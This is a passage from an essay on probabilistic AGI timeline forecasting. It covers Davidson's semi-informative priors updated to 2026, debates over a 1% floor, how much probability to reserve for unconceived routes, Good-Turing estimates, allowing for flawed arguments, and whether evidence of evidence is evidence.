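He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, without using a formula. He called all of the arguments weak and said that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. In the table, changing 1/300 by a factor of three either way gives probabilities from about 1.5% to 9% for 2036. The reference classes therefore rule out Laplace's 50% and the extremely small starting numbers, but leave a wide range in between.

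### Counting effort instead of years

AI research involved a handful of people in 1960 and tens of thousands in 2020, so Davidson tried two other ways of counting attempts. In one, each 1% increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI counts as an attempt. He used percentages because he didn't know how much work AGI would need, even to within a few powers of ten. Research effort in the United States had grown by about 4.3% a year since 1930, and he took that as the typical rate for his reference classes. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over two decades. At those rates, a year of AI research counts as much as about two and a half years of typical research, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

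In the other version, each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run counts as an attempt. To set a first-trial probability, Davidson had to compare computing with research. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half doublings, while the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this gave a probability of 7% by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Starting points he took from biology, such as the computation in a human brain over thirty years, gave higher figures, and his central estimate for the computing version was 15%.

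Davidson then mixed the versions, giving 30% to each way of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Because AGI had not arrived by 2020, he reduced the weight of versions that had made it likely by then. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100. The 13% for 2060 that Karnofsky cited comes from the same work. Epoch AI's guide to the method, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives about 11% for 2050.

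Starting with a lower probability of AGI can lead to a higher one later. Davidson gave the example of someone who starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule, which begins with a probability of 1/2. By 2020, the absence of AGI has raised the weight on "impossible" to more than 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 1.6%. If the same person replaces Laplace's 1/2 with 1/100, the chance by 2036 is 6.3%, because the absence of AGI is less surprising and shifts less weight to "impossible".

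### Objections to the method

Reviewers proposed other reference classes, and Davidson agreed that the choice was subjective. He had picked his four partly because he could get a number from them. He argued that several weak comparisons can together narrow the range, even if none is convincing alone.

Sempere suspected that Davidson had counted the 65 years without AGI twice, first by lowering the starting number because AGI is "highly ambitious" and then by lowering it again for the 65 failures. People call AGI highly ambitious partly because nobody has built it in that time. Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, since a machine able to do nearly all human work was plainly a large goal. But he admitted that hindsight may have influenced his range, in which case his forecasts are too low.

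Another objection is that the chance of success can't have been the same every year, because researchers have to take many steps in order and had no hope of finishing them in 1957. Davidson discussed this in his reply to a review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He built versions of his model in which AGI needs several separate achievements, and kept the chance of success within the first hundred years fixed. This gave the early years much less probability and the later ones somewhat more. With a starting point equivalent to 1/300, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and 6.9% for a hundred.

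This works only because the model treats the number of missing achievements as unknown. If a forecaster is sure that three independent breakthroughs remain, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of getting all three by then is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. People who think that AGI needs several new ideas have something like this in mind. But the low figure assumes that the breakthroughs are independent, so that finding two of them quickly would not raise the chance of finding the third.

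The start date matters less than one might expect. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting the count in 2000 gives 4.8% by 2036, and starting in 1650, when philosophers began to describe reasoning as the handling of symbols, gives 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, which someone could defend by arguing that people have tried to automate their work since then, gives 0.2%. Davidson argued that a year in antiquity should count for less than a modern one because it saw far less technical progress. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast rose to about 3%.

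One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the same guide as posted on the forum LessWrong, called the prior useless, saying that there is no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly state, let alone one that reveals anything about later trials. Nobody ran a trial in 1956, but the first-trial probability can be translated into a claim about how long the work will take, such as a 25% chance within a century, which people can debate without believing in trials.

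Davidson thought such a method would not give a respectable probability to just anything, such as someone finding the philosopher's stone, because the inputs would differ. No serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people searched for it for centuries without success, and experts think it impossible, whereas most of them think AGI is possible in principle. A forecaster can know who is trying, and for how long, without any argument about how the thing would work. Some facts of this kind are available for unknown AI methods too.

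### The same calculation in 2026

Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had been in isolation since 1956 and each year heard only how many people worked on AI, how much computing they used, and whether AGI existed yet. He used a demanding definition of AGI: programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. By that definition, this person has heard that AGI doesn't exist six more times by the end of 2026 than in Davidson's calculation. Ten years remain until the end of 2036. The table reruns his formula with the six extra years and assumes that research kept growing by 11% a year.

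| First-trial probability | Counting years, from 2020 | Counting years, from 2026 | Counting research, from 2020 | Counting research, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 13% | 8.3% |

Every figure has fallen by three-eighths, because six of the sixteen years have gone.

The computing version needs an assumption about growth. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run has grown a thousandfold since GPT-3, the largest that Davidson knew of in 2020, and will grow another thousandfold by 2036. In his central case, a chance of 1/300 a year means an even chance of AGI within the first 27 powers of ten of growth in computing. About 18 of these passed between 1956 and 2020. With three more since then and three to come, the chance by 2036 is 3/(27 + 18 + 3 + 3), or about 6%. A thousandfold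 increase since GPT-3 would also be nearly half of the growth that Davidson allowed for up to 2036 in his cautious forecast, if growth combines changes in spending and in the price of computing, as he had it, and is measured as a multiple rather than in powers of ten.

Davidson calculated in advance how his overall estimate, an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, would fall if AGI did not arrive in the meantime. It would be 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, and about 4% if it had not arrived by the end of 2028. Both figures assume the growth in research and computing that he expected in 2021.

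On this method, AGI by 2036 has become less likely over the six years in which AI advanced from GPT-3 to systems that some executives call AGI. The arithmetic is right, but the person in isolation doesn't know about that progress. Davidson was clear that he had left out how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving, and that this might be the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this evidence should lower the probability for the next few years, because the best systems were still far from AGI. By 2026, leaving it out makes the figures much too low. If the progress since 2020 is twenty times as probable in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, it raises the probability from 4.6% to 49%. Forecasters can dispute the factor of twenty, but their forecasts have to take this evidence into account.

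The prior is more useful for testing very low numbers. Bouchard put the probability of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%. If each year counts as one trial and the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of AGI in the seven years after 2025 is 1.9%. A chance of 0.1% would require a first-trial probability of about 1 in 7,000, which implies an even chance, as of 1956, that AGI would take more than seven thousand years. Bouchard also had specific arguments against language models, and somebody who accepts them should go below 1.9%, since that figure covers every route to AGI. But those arguments have little bearing on unknown methods, and they would have to remove about 95% of the probability to bring it down even to 0.1%.

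### Is there a floor of 1%?

Some people think we can reject such low numbers without an elaborate calculation. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) said that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, which is a more demanding standard than AGI.

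A commenter called fergusq answered that, out of all possible decades, any single one deserves "way less than 1%", and that only evidence could raise it. This again applies the principle of indifference, now to decades. If superintelligence is going to arrive eventually and no decade gets more than 1%, the probability has to be spread over at least a thousand years, or several thousand if each decade gets "way less". Someone who thinks superintelligence is probably impossible can give each decade less without spreading the probability over so long a period, but they would need to defend that belief. Another commenter, David Mathers, tried supposing a 25% chance of AGI within the next hundred years, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly.

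Chappell replied that the present decade is not a random one, because AI has recently made progress that surprised almost everyone, and a fair number of experts think that more such progress could soon lead to superintelligence. He thought it unlikely that superintelligence would arrive before any such signs or centuries after them. He also suggested imagining a list, drawn up at the end of history, of the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He thought no one could credibly deny that the present belongs on it. Chappell didn't spell out the arithmetic, but if superintelligence is equally likely to come out of any period on the list, there is a 1% chance that it comes out of the present one.

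That is also indifference, applied to breakthrough periods instead of decades. Chappell's division is better because it uses something known about the present, but it doesn't show that every reasonable person must give at least 1%. In January 2026, the formula that counts years gave AGI a 1.3% chance within five years if the first-trial probability was 1/300, and 0.5% if it was 1/1,000, a value Davidson also considered reasonable. Superintelligence would be somewhat less likely than AGI in both cases. Justifying a firm minimum of 1% therefore requires an argument from the recent progress.

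The commenter disputed that argument, saying that most of the ideas behind current AI are old, that the transformer design of 2017 is the only major new one in a decade, and that superintelligence needs something else entirely. The commenter noted that Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated hopes for Charles Babbage's planned computing machine in 1843, and that the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. Chappell answered that Lovelace's contemporaries could have thought a hurdle about 99% likely and still considered rapid progress more likely in their own time than in an arbitrary decade.

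Mathers thought that the commenter was too sure that current methods are irrelevant. Someone who is 90% sure of this, and who gives superintelligence a 10% chance within five years if current methods are relevant, already gives it a 1% chance overall, before counting unknown methods. To stay far below 1%, the commenter would need to be nearly certain both that current methods are irrelevant and that nobody will soon find a method that works.

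## How much probability should be left for what nobody has thought of?

Suppose a forecaster assumes that AGI will arrive eventually and asks which route will lead to it first. She gives 40% to scaling up current methods, 30% to a new architecture already proposed, and 10% to brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). The remaining 20% goes to the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of these routes will be first. She can give reasons for the other figures, but the 20% seems to be just what remained after she assigned them.

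The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the catch-all in 1970. He wanted scientists to stay open to theories that nobody had formulated, but to calculate probabilities only among the hypotheses they were investigating. The forecaster could do this by setting the 20% aside and dividing her other figures by 0.8, which gives 50% for scaling, 37.5% for the new architecture and 12.5% for emulation. These figures are enough to show which of the three is most likely. But they hold only if the list is complete, so the 50% is not her overall probability that scaling gets there first.

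### What scientists have failed to think of

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have good reason to think there are good theories they haven't conceived. Scientists often reason by elimination: they list the plausible explanations, rule out all but one, and accept the last. This works only if the true explanation is on the list. According to *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023), Stanford argues from history that the list is often incomplete. Scientists have repeatedly accepted new theories, each time showing that their predecessors had missed at least one good alternative, so today's scientists have probably missed some too.

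Samuel Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, works out how much this limits reasoning by elimination. When evidence rules out a hypothesis, Bayes' rule shares its probability among the remaining ones in proportion to what they already had. If none of the evidence counts against the catch-all, the catch-all gets its share too. The highest probability that a listed hypothesis H can reach is therefore

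P(H) / (P(H) + P(catch-all)).

If researchers show that neither brain emulation nor the proposed architecture can work, the forecaster's probability for scaling rises from 40% to 0.4/0.6, or 67%, and her catch-all rises from 20% to 33%. If she had started with equal probabilities for scaling and the catch-all, scaling could never have passed 50%, however many rivals she eliminated. Ruhmkorff points out that Kyle Stanford's argument would give the catch-all at least as much probability as the best listed theory, because it implies that some unconceived theory is probably just as plausible.

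The limit no longer holds if scientists find evidence against the catch-all. Ruhmkorff suggests that such evidence might come from theories that stay the same for a very long time despite serious efforts to replace them. It would also help if theories from different fields fitted together, and if people with unpopular ideas could get funding, since someone would then probably have found any good alternatives. AI research does badly on these tests. The methods most researchers favour have changed within the last fifteen years, and Sutton has complained that fundamental research is hard to fund. A forecaster therefore can't count the shortage of known alternatives as much evidence against unknown ones.

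Ruhmkorff doesn't accept Kyle Stanford's conclusion, however. The historical cases show that people are bad at noticing good alternatives when these exist, but not that any exist now. Evidence on that may take centuries to arrive. In the meantime, Ruhmkorff tentatively allows scientists to be optimistic or pessimistic about their best theories. This gives forecasters a wide choice of probabilities, but they still have to explain the one they choose, since other people may rely on it.

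A list can also be complete but of little use. Ruhmkorff gives the example of human origins. Either humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, or both in Africa and elsewhere, or they didn't evolve at all, and these options cover everything. But genetic evidence has turned the debate into a comparison of many theories about how much different archaic populations contributed, and the list doesn't help choose between them. The forecaster's list of routes may have the same problem. If engineers keep changing language models a little at a time until the result has almost nothing in common with those of 2026, people will disagree about whether scaling or a new architecture produced it.

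### Can the catch-all have a probability?

Several philosophers think nobody can sensibly assign a probability to the catch-all. Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) collects their statements. Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability", and Richard Bradley asked on what basis anyone could choose a probability for possibilities they know nothing about. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn said that the catch-all lacks the theory that normally helps people judge how plausible a hypothesis is.

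De Canson reconstructs the reasoning behind these remarks. People assign a probability to a hypothesis by asking how well it fits the evidence. They can't do this for the catch-all because they don't know what it implies about the world. Physicists in 1890 could compare two classical theories by checking their predictions, but they couldn't check the predictions of a theory nobody had written down.

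She answers that people can know useful things about a possibility without knowing what it is. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and has considered only that it might be a novel or a poetry collection. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the book is quite likely to be something else, and the person can conclude this without knowing what else it could be. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories later turned out to be false may reasonably expect current ones to turn out false too.

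She also argues that named possibilities can have the same problem as catch-alls. If a physicist tells her that the two candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, she understands neither any better than "something else". The person with the wrapped book may have no idea whether their friend prefers novels to poems, but be fairly confident that the book is neither.

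De Canson is right that the catch-all can have a probability. But in her examples, somebody knows a relevant fact, such as the friend's taste in books. AI forecasters need such facts too, and at most they have a short and messy record of where earlier advances came from. The objectors are therefore right that the probability will often be a poor estimate, although the same is true of the 30% for the new architecture.

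In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson raise a different doubt, that to define "everything not on my list", a person seems to need a grasp of all the possibilities, including those they can't describe. They admit that this worry may rule out too much, because people have credences about many things they couldn't spell out. They accept that a person may use a catch-all, but deny that rationality requires everyone to have one. The worry matters little in AI forecasting, because once AGI exists, people will be able to check the claim "the first AGI came by a route that was not on this list", even though nobody can describe the route today.

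De Canson argues that the standard rules of probability already commit people to a catch-all, meaning a probability for "none of these". Anyone who assigns a probability to a claim must also assign one to its negation, so a forecaster who gives the listed routes a combined 80% has given the catch-all 20%. Some philosophers avoid this by changing the rules, for example by using a range of values instead of one number.

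### When a new possibility turns up

Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility that one had not considered before. De Canson begins with three kinds of it, using the wrapped book:

- *Orthogonal* growth adds a question that cuts across the old possibilities. The person realises that the book could be a paperback or a hardback, whatever its genre.
- *Internal* growth divides one of the old possibilities. The person realises that a book of poems could contain verse or prose poems.
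- *Lateral* growth adds a possibility that excludes all of the old ones. The person realises that the book could be a collection of short stories.

Most philosophers think that only lateral growth causes problems, since the new possibility seems to come from nowhere. De Canson replies that it comes from the catch-all. The person already had "something else" on the list and now divides it into "short stories" and "something else still", just as they earlier divided "poems" into verse and prose. She concludes that the distinction between internal and lateral growth does not hold, and that all awareness growth means distinguishing things one used to group together.

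This shows the forecaster where a new possibility fits, but not how much probability to give it. Suppose she reads about growing large networks of living human neurons in a laboratory and training them, a route she had never considered. Assume she counts the result as artificial. The table gives three ways she might respond, with invented figures.

| Route to the first AGI | Before | New route draws only on the catch-all | Catch-all restored to 20% | Old ratios change |
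|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling current methods | 40% | 40% | 37.5% | 40% |
| New architecture | 30% | 30% | 28.1% | 30% |
| Brain emulation | 10% | 10% | 9.4% | 5% |
| Living neurons | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Catch-all | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |

The simplest response is to take the 5% for living neurons out of the catch-all and leave everything else alone. The philosopher of science John Earman called this "shaving off". But the catch-all then shrinks each time someone thinks of a new route. If each new route takes a quarter of what is left, five new routes reduce it from 20% to under 5%. The forecaster would then be more confident that the list is complete, even though it has proved incomplete five times.

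She might therefore restore the catch-all to 20% by scaling down the probabilities of the older routes. Ruhmkorff mentions that Kyle Stanford's argument may even be grounds for raising the catch-all after such a discovery, since the discovery is another case of somebody missing a good alternative. Shrinking the catch-all makes more sense if the number of possible routes is small and the forecaster is working through them. She would have some reason to believe this if new routes were turning up less and less often.

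Both responses keep the ratios among the old routes. Scaling remains four times as likely as emulation, and the new architecture three times as likely. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed this as a general rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism. For any two incompatible possibilities A and B that a person had already considered,

old P(A) / old P(B) = new P(A) / new P(B).

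Reverse Bayesianism changes existing probabilities no more than necessary when someone thinks of a new possibility. In *The Problem of New Theories*, Sara Aronowitz gives the example of someone who finds pears in the fridge and thinks that either a roommate went shopping or nobody did. They then notice that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and it occurs to them that their friend Nina, who grows pears, may have visited. Under reverse Bayesianism, the two original possibilities both lose probability to the new one, but the ratio between their probabilities stays the same.

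Steele and Stefánsson argue that this rule fails whenever the new possibility is relevant to the comparison between the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. That explains the visit without an affair, so "affair" should lose probability relative to "warm friends". Similarly, once nineteenth-century physicists had heard of special relativity, it made sense for them to reconsider whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed, a question they could already have asked.

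The rule can fail even when people only subdivide possibilities they already had. In another example from Steele and Stefánsson, a person expects a film to be either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and then realises that the language could be easy or hard. The person thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language. Because the person also associates easy language with thrillers, this realisation raises the probability of a thriller relative to a comedy.

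Defenders of the rule could say that the person in these examples first becomes aware of a new possibility, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then learns something from it, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because no new information arrives between the two steps. The dispute makes no difference to a forecaster, since the final probabilities are the same either way.

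The last column of the table shows a case where the forecaster might break the rule. Training living neurons would not require the detailed brain scan that emulation needs. She might think that the research needed for emulation would let people build AGI from living neurons years before emulation was ready. Only one route can be first, so she moves five percentage points from emulation to living neurons. Scaling is now eight times as likely as emulation, up from four. Reverse Bayesianism is a sensible default, but a forecaster should check whether a new route is more likely to overtake some of the old ones than others.

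The probability she gives the new route should also depend on how she came across it. Aronowitz notes that some theories are worked out in stages from evidence, while others come to people on a whim. The forecaster has much more reason to take 5% or 10% seriously if a laboratory has already trained a dish of neurons to do something difficult than if the route came to her as an idle thought.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

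Forecasters can choose the size of the catch-all by looking at how often it would have been needed before. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whose model Steele and Stefánsson mention, base the size on a person's past experience of being unaware of things. Statisticians have a similar method that uses counts.

The method goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) defines the quantity they wanted to estimate, the missing mass, as the total probability of all the kinds that a sample has not yet included. An ecologist who has caught a hundred butterflies, for example, may want to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species she hasn't caught. The Good-Turing estimate is

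number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

We can see why this is reasonable by setting aside each butterfly in turn and checking whether its species appears among the other ninety-nine. If twelve of the hundred were the only ones of their species, the species would be missing twelve times. The next butterfly should therefore belong to a new species about 12% of the time.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model is asked fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answers Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three answers appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next answer will be new is 3/15, or 20%. The true chance, in the distribution used for the example, is 21%.

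That is very close, but a sample this small could easily have given a different estimate. If one of the eight "Saudi Arabia" answers had instead named a country that appeared nowhere else, the estimate would have been 4/15, or 27%. If the model had said Saudi Arabia instead of Qatar, it would have been 2/15, or 13%. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50%, by more when more of the evidence consists of kinds seen only once. Here it only raises the estimate from 20% to 20.4%.

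A forecaster could try the same with AI. Suppose she sorts twenty landmark AI programs by their main method and counts ten neural networks, five search programs, two systems of logical rules and three programs that each use a unique method. The Good-Turing estimate is then a 3/20, or 15%, chance that the next landmark uses a new kind of method. But if she sorts the neural networks more finely and five turn out to be the only ones of their type, there are eight kinds seen once and the estimate rises to 40%. The principle of indifference has the same weakness, because its answer also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities.

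The method also assumes that each observation is an independent draw from a fixed set of probabilities. This is roughly true of butterflies in a field, but AI researchers copy whatever worked last time, so landmarks aren't independent. Even with independent draws, no estimator of the missing mass is reliable for every distribution, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains. The count also estimates the chance that the next landmark uses a new method, not the chance that the first AGI does. It is still useful as a check, because a forecaster who sets the catch-all at 1% should be able to explain why surprises will be so much rarer than they have been among her twenty landmarks.

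### Allowing for a flawed argument

Forecasters can also leave room for the unknown by asking how likely it is that their own argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to do this for catastrophes with very low estimated probabilities, such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. When experts calculate the probability of an event X, their figure assumes that their argument is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

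P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The possible flaw then adds one in a million to the reader's estimate, which is a thousand times the report's figure and accounts for almost all of the total.

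Ord and colleagues give evidence that one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate of how often arguments are flawed. One study they cite estimated that if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues recommend judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately, because any of them can be wrong while the others are fine. For example, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones, although the physics was sound.

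Bouchard's forecast is a good case for the formula. Suppose that Bouchard's figure of "well below 0.1%" for AGI by 2032 means 0.05%. If the arguments behind it fail, a forecaster could fall back on a prior that uses no specific arguments, such as the 1.9% that Davidson's method gives for those seven years with a first-trial probability of 1/300. With a 10% chance that the arguments fail, the total is

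0.05% × 0.9 + 1.9% × 0.1 = 0.235%,

nearly five times the original figure. To stay below 0.1%, Bouchard would have to be more than 97% sure that the arguments are sound. That is a lot of confidence to place in a case about which research will succeed, when about one in nine of the statistical results in those two leading journals contained an error.

In general, allowing for flaws could just as well lower a probability as raise it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But when an estimate is extremely low, the allowance raises it, because almost any other number is higher. Extremely high estimates come down for the same reason. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an election model gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. The essay's author would be much less confident than that, even with no other information about the election.

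Ord and colleagues say that correcting for possible flaws in an argument hardly matters for moderate probabilities, but they have in mind arguments that are very unlikely to be flawed. Arguments about AI timelines are much less reliable. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of AGI by some date. If a forecaster is 70% confident in the model and would give 30% without it, her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%, or 51%.

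Any argument could be flawed, but a separate argument for the same conclusion reduces the risk of relying on a mistake. If Bouchard had two independent arguments for 0.05%, each with a 10% chance of failing, both would fail only 1% of the time and the total would be about 0.07%. Two arguments that used the same estimate of the brain's computing power would help much less, because an error in that estimate could undermine both.

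To use the formula, the forecaster still has to estimate how likely AGI is if her argument fails, and she can't use that argument to do it. She can ignore this fallback estimate only if multiplying it by the chance that the argument is flawed gives a number that is small compared with the argument's own estimate.

### Checking whether every hypothesis does badly

The probability given to the catch-all can also change as results come in. A hypothesis that assigns probabilities to future results implies how often those results should be surprising. If the results are much more surprising than any listed hypothesis implies, the right hypothesis is probably missing from the list.

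Suppose a forecaster uses three hypotheses about AI progress to predict the best score on some test every quarter. Each hypothesis gives a range that should contain the score 80% of the time. After ten quarters, even the most successful hypothesis has been right only four times. If its ranges really had an 80% chance of containing the score, and each quarter's result were independent of the others, it would be right four times or fewer only about 0.6% of the time.

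The forecaster can't say what an unlisted hypothesis would have predicted, but she can guess how often her listed ones would do this badly if they were all wrong. Suppose she guesses 20%. The result is then about 31 times as likely under the catch-all as under the listed hypotheses, which raises the catch-all's probability from 10% to about 78%. She should now spend her time looking for a new hypothesis instead of choosing among the old ones.

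If outcomes mostly fall within the predicted ranges, the catch-all loses probability. If a particular hypothesis were true, at least eight of ten outcomes would fall within its ranges about 68% of the time. If the forecaster thinks the hypothesis would do that well only 30% of the time when the truth is not on her list, such a result cuts the odds of the catch-all relative to that hypothesis by more than half. Evidence of this kind can raise a hypothesis above Ruhmkorff's limit, but it is weak at first because a wrong hypothesis can predict well for years before it fails.

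Forecasters sometimes get this kind of warning from a single result, as Lifland and his colleagues did when AI progress sped up more than any version of their model had made likely. One such surprise can be bad luck, but several in a row would be a strong reason to doubt every version.

### Do forecasters need to write the number down?

Yudkowsky recommended this kind of test in a work of fiction, where a character teaches a class about "all other hypotheses". The character says that there are always better hypotheses than the ones we have, but that knowing this doesn't help anyone decide what to do. In practice, people seldom put a number on the hypotheses they haven't considered. They use the relative odds of the ones they have, and search harder for new ones when their predictions keep failing. They may also make their estimates less confident, or more pessimistic if ignorance is unlikely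 to help with the problem.

One reader replied that people who make their estimates less confident in this way do so by a definite amount, which depends on how likely they think it is that all their hypotheses are wrong and on what they expect in that case. The reader saw no reason in principle why they couldn't write both figures down.

Yudkowsky's approach is good enough for many purposes. A foundation choosing between research on scaling and research on brain emulation can often go by their relative odds, although it may miss a better use of its money. But relative odds are not enough for forecasting a date, because the forecast has to include every route.

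Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2036, and she lowers this to 50% to allow for things she hasn't thought of. She may think there is a 25% chance that the model is wrong, and a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if it is. Or she may think there is only a one in six chance that the model is wrong, but that AGI by 2036 is impossible if it is. Both give 50%, so readers can't tell from the adjustment alone how likely she thinks it is that the model is wrong. If she publishes both the chance that the model is wrong and the chance of AGI by 2036 if it is, a reader who thinks an unknown method could bring AGI sooner can change the second figure and recalculate.

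## Should knowing that unexamined arguments exist move a credence?

A forecaster who has left room for routes that nobody has thought of may also know of arguments that she hasn't read. Suppose she gives 20% to the claim that something other than language models will lead to AGI by 2036, and she knows of a long report arguing for this claim but hasn't read it. Reading it would move her up to 50% if she found it sound, or down to 10% if she found it unsound, because a serious attempt to make the case would then have failed.

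Her credence now has to equal the average of the credences she expects to have after reading the report, weighted by how likely each of them is. If s is the probability that she will find the report sound, then

20% = s × 50% + (1 − s) × 10%,

so s is 25%. By staying at 20%, she already treats the report as having one chance in four of being sound. If that seems right to her, she has no reason to move before reading it. If she thinks the report is as likely to be sound as not, the average is 30%. She should then either move to 30% now or admit that the report would change her mind less than she said.

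People who warn a forecaster that there may be strong arguments she hasn't seen are probably right, but she has reason to change her credence only if she expects those arguments, on average, to raise or lower it. This holds however many unread reports there are.

### When the existence of a report is evidence

The forecaster in that calculation had already accounted for the report's existence. Someone who has just heard about a report may learn something from its existence alone. Suppose she gives the claim a 20% probability and thinks that somebody would have written such a report with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises her odds from 1:4 to 1.5:4 and her credence to about 27%.

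She may still expect that reading the report will move her to 50% if it is sound and to 10% if it isn't. But if her credence is 27% now, she has to give the report about a 43% chance of being sound.

The 0.9 and the 0.6 depend on why people write reports. If a foundation pays for a favourable case for every proposed route to AGI, the report would exist whether or not the claim is true, so its existence is no evidence. If the author had argued the opposite for years, the ratio could be well above 1.5. The forecaster can often find out in a few minutes who wrote a report and who paid for it, before she has time to read it.

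### Evidence of evidence

In 2007 the philosopher Richard Feldman proposed the rule that "evidence of evidence is evidence". Eder and Brössel, in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, quote his example of two detectives working on the same crime. One has evidence against a suspect called Lefty and the other against a suspect called Righty, so each reasonably believes their own suspect did it. Then each hears that the other detective has equally good evidence against the other suspect. Feldman thinks both should suspend judgement, although neither has seen the other's evidence.

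That seems right for the detectives, but the rule doesn't hold in general. Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, gives a counterexample. Someone draws a card from an ordinary pack, John sees it, and we learn only that it is black. This doubles the chance that John knows it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, and knowing that would prove that it is an ace. So we have evidence that John has evidence for an ace, but the chance of an ace is still 1/13 (4/52 before and 2/26 now).

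Suppose a forecaster learns that an unread report on AI timelines is about computing power. The report is now more likely to contain a strong argument that today's computers are already powerful enough for AGI. It may also be more likely, by the same amount, to contain a strong argument that they are nowhere near powerful enough. If so, learning the subject should not change her credence that AGI will arrive soon, and she would be mistaken to raise it because of the first possibility alone.

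Fitelson also considers a version of the rule that combines the evidence we have with the evidence we think someone else has. Suppose we learn that Joe has a full head of white hair. This makes it more likely that John, who knows Joe's age, knows that Joe is over 35, and being over 35 makes baldness more likely. But these two facts together don't suggest that Joe is bald, because he has a full head of hair.

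In his later version, Feldman claims only that someone who has evidence of another person's evidence must have some evidence for the claim. Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, point out that this is true but trivial. Anyone who knows that a card is black also knows that it is "black or an ace". Four of the 28 cards that fit this description are aces, so taken by itself the description makes an ace more likely.

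Tal and Comesaña think the rule should be about whether good evidence exists, not whether John has a particular piece of it. In Fitelson's example, learning that the card is black doesn't change the chance that John can prove it is an ace, since he could prove it for any of the four aces. They add an exception for news that undermines the evidence it reports. Someone who hears "there is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it didn't" has heard of evidence for rain but has no reason to believe it rained.

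Eder and Brössel object that this definition counts too much as evidence of evidence. They say that learning a card is a spade supports the existence of a true statement that would prove it to be an ace, namely that it is the ace of spades. The objection doesn't work, because such a statement exists only if the card is an ace, and the chance of that is still 1 in 13. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, finds that two earlier attacks on the principle also fail, then constructs another that McCutcheon thinks succeeds.

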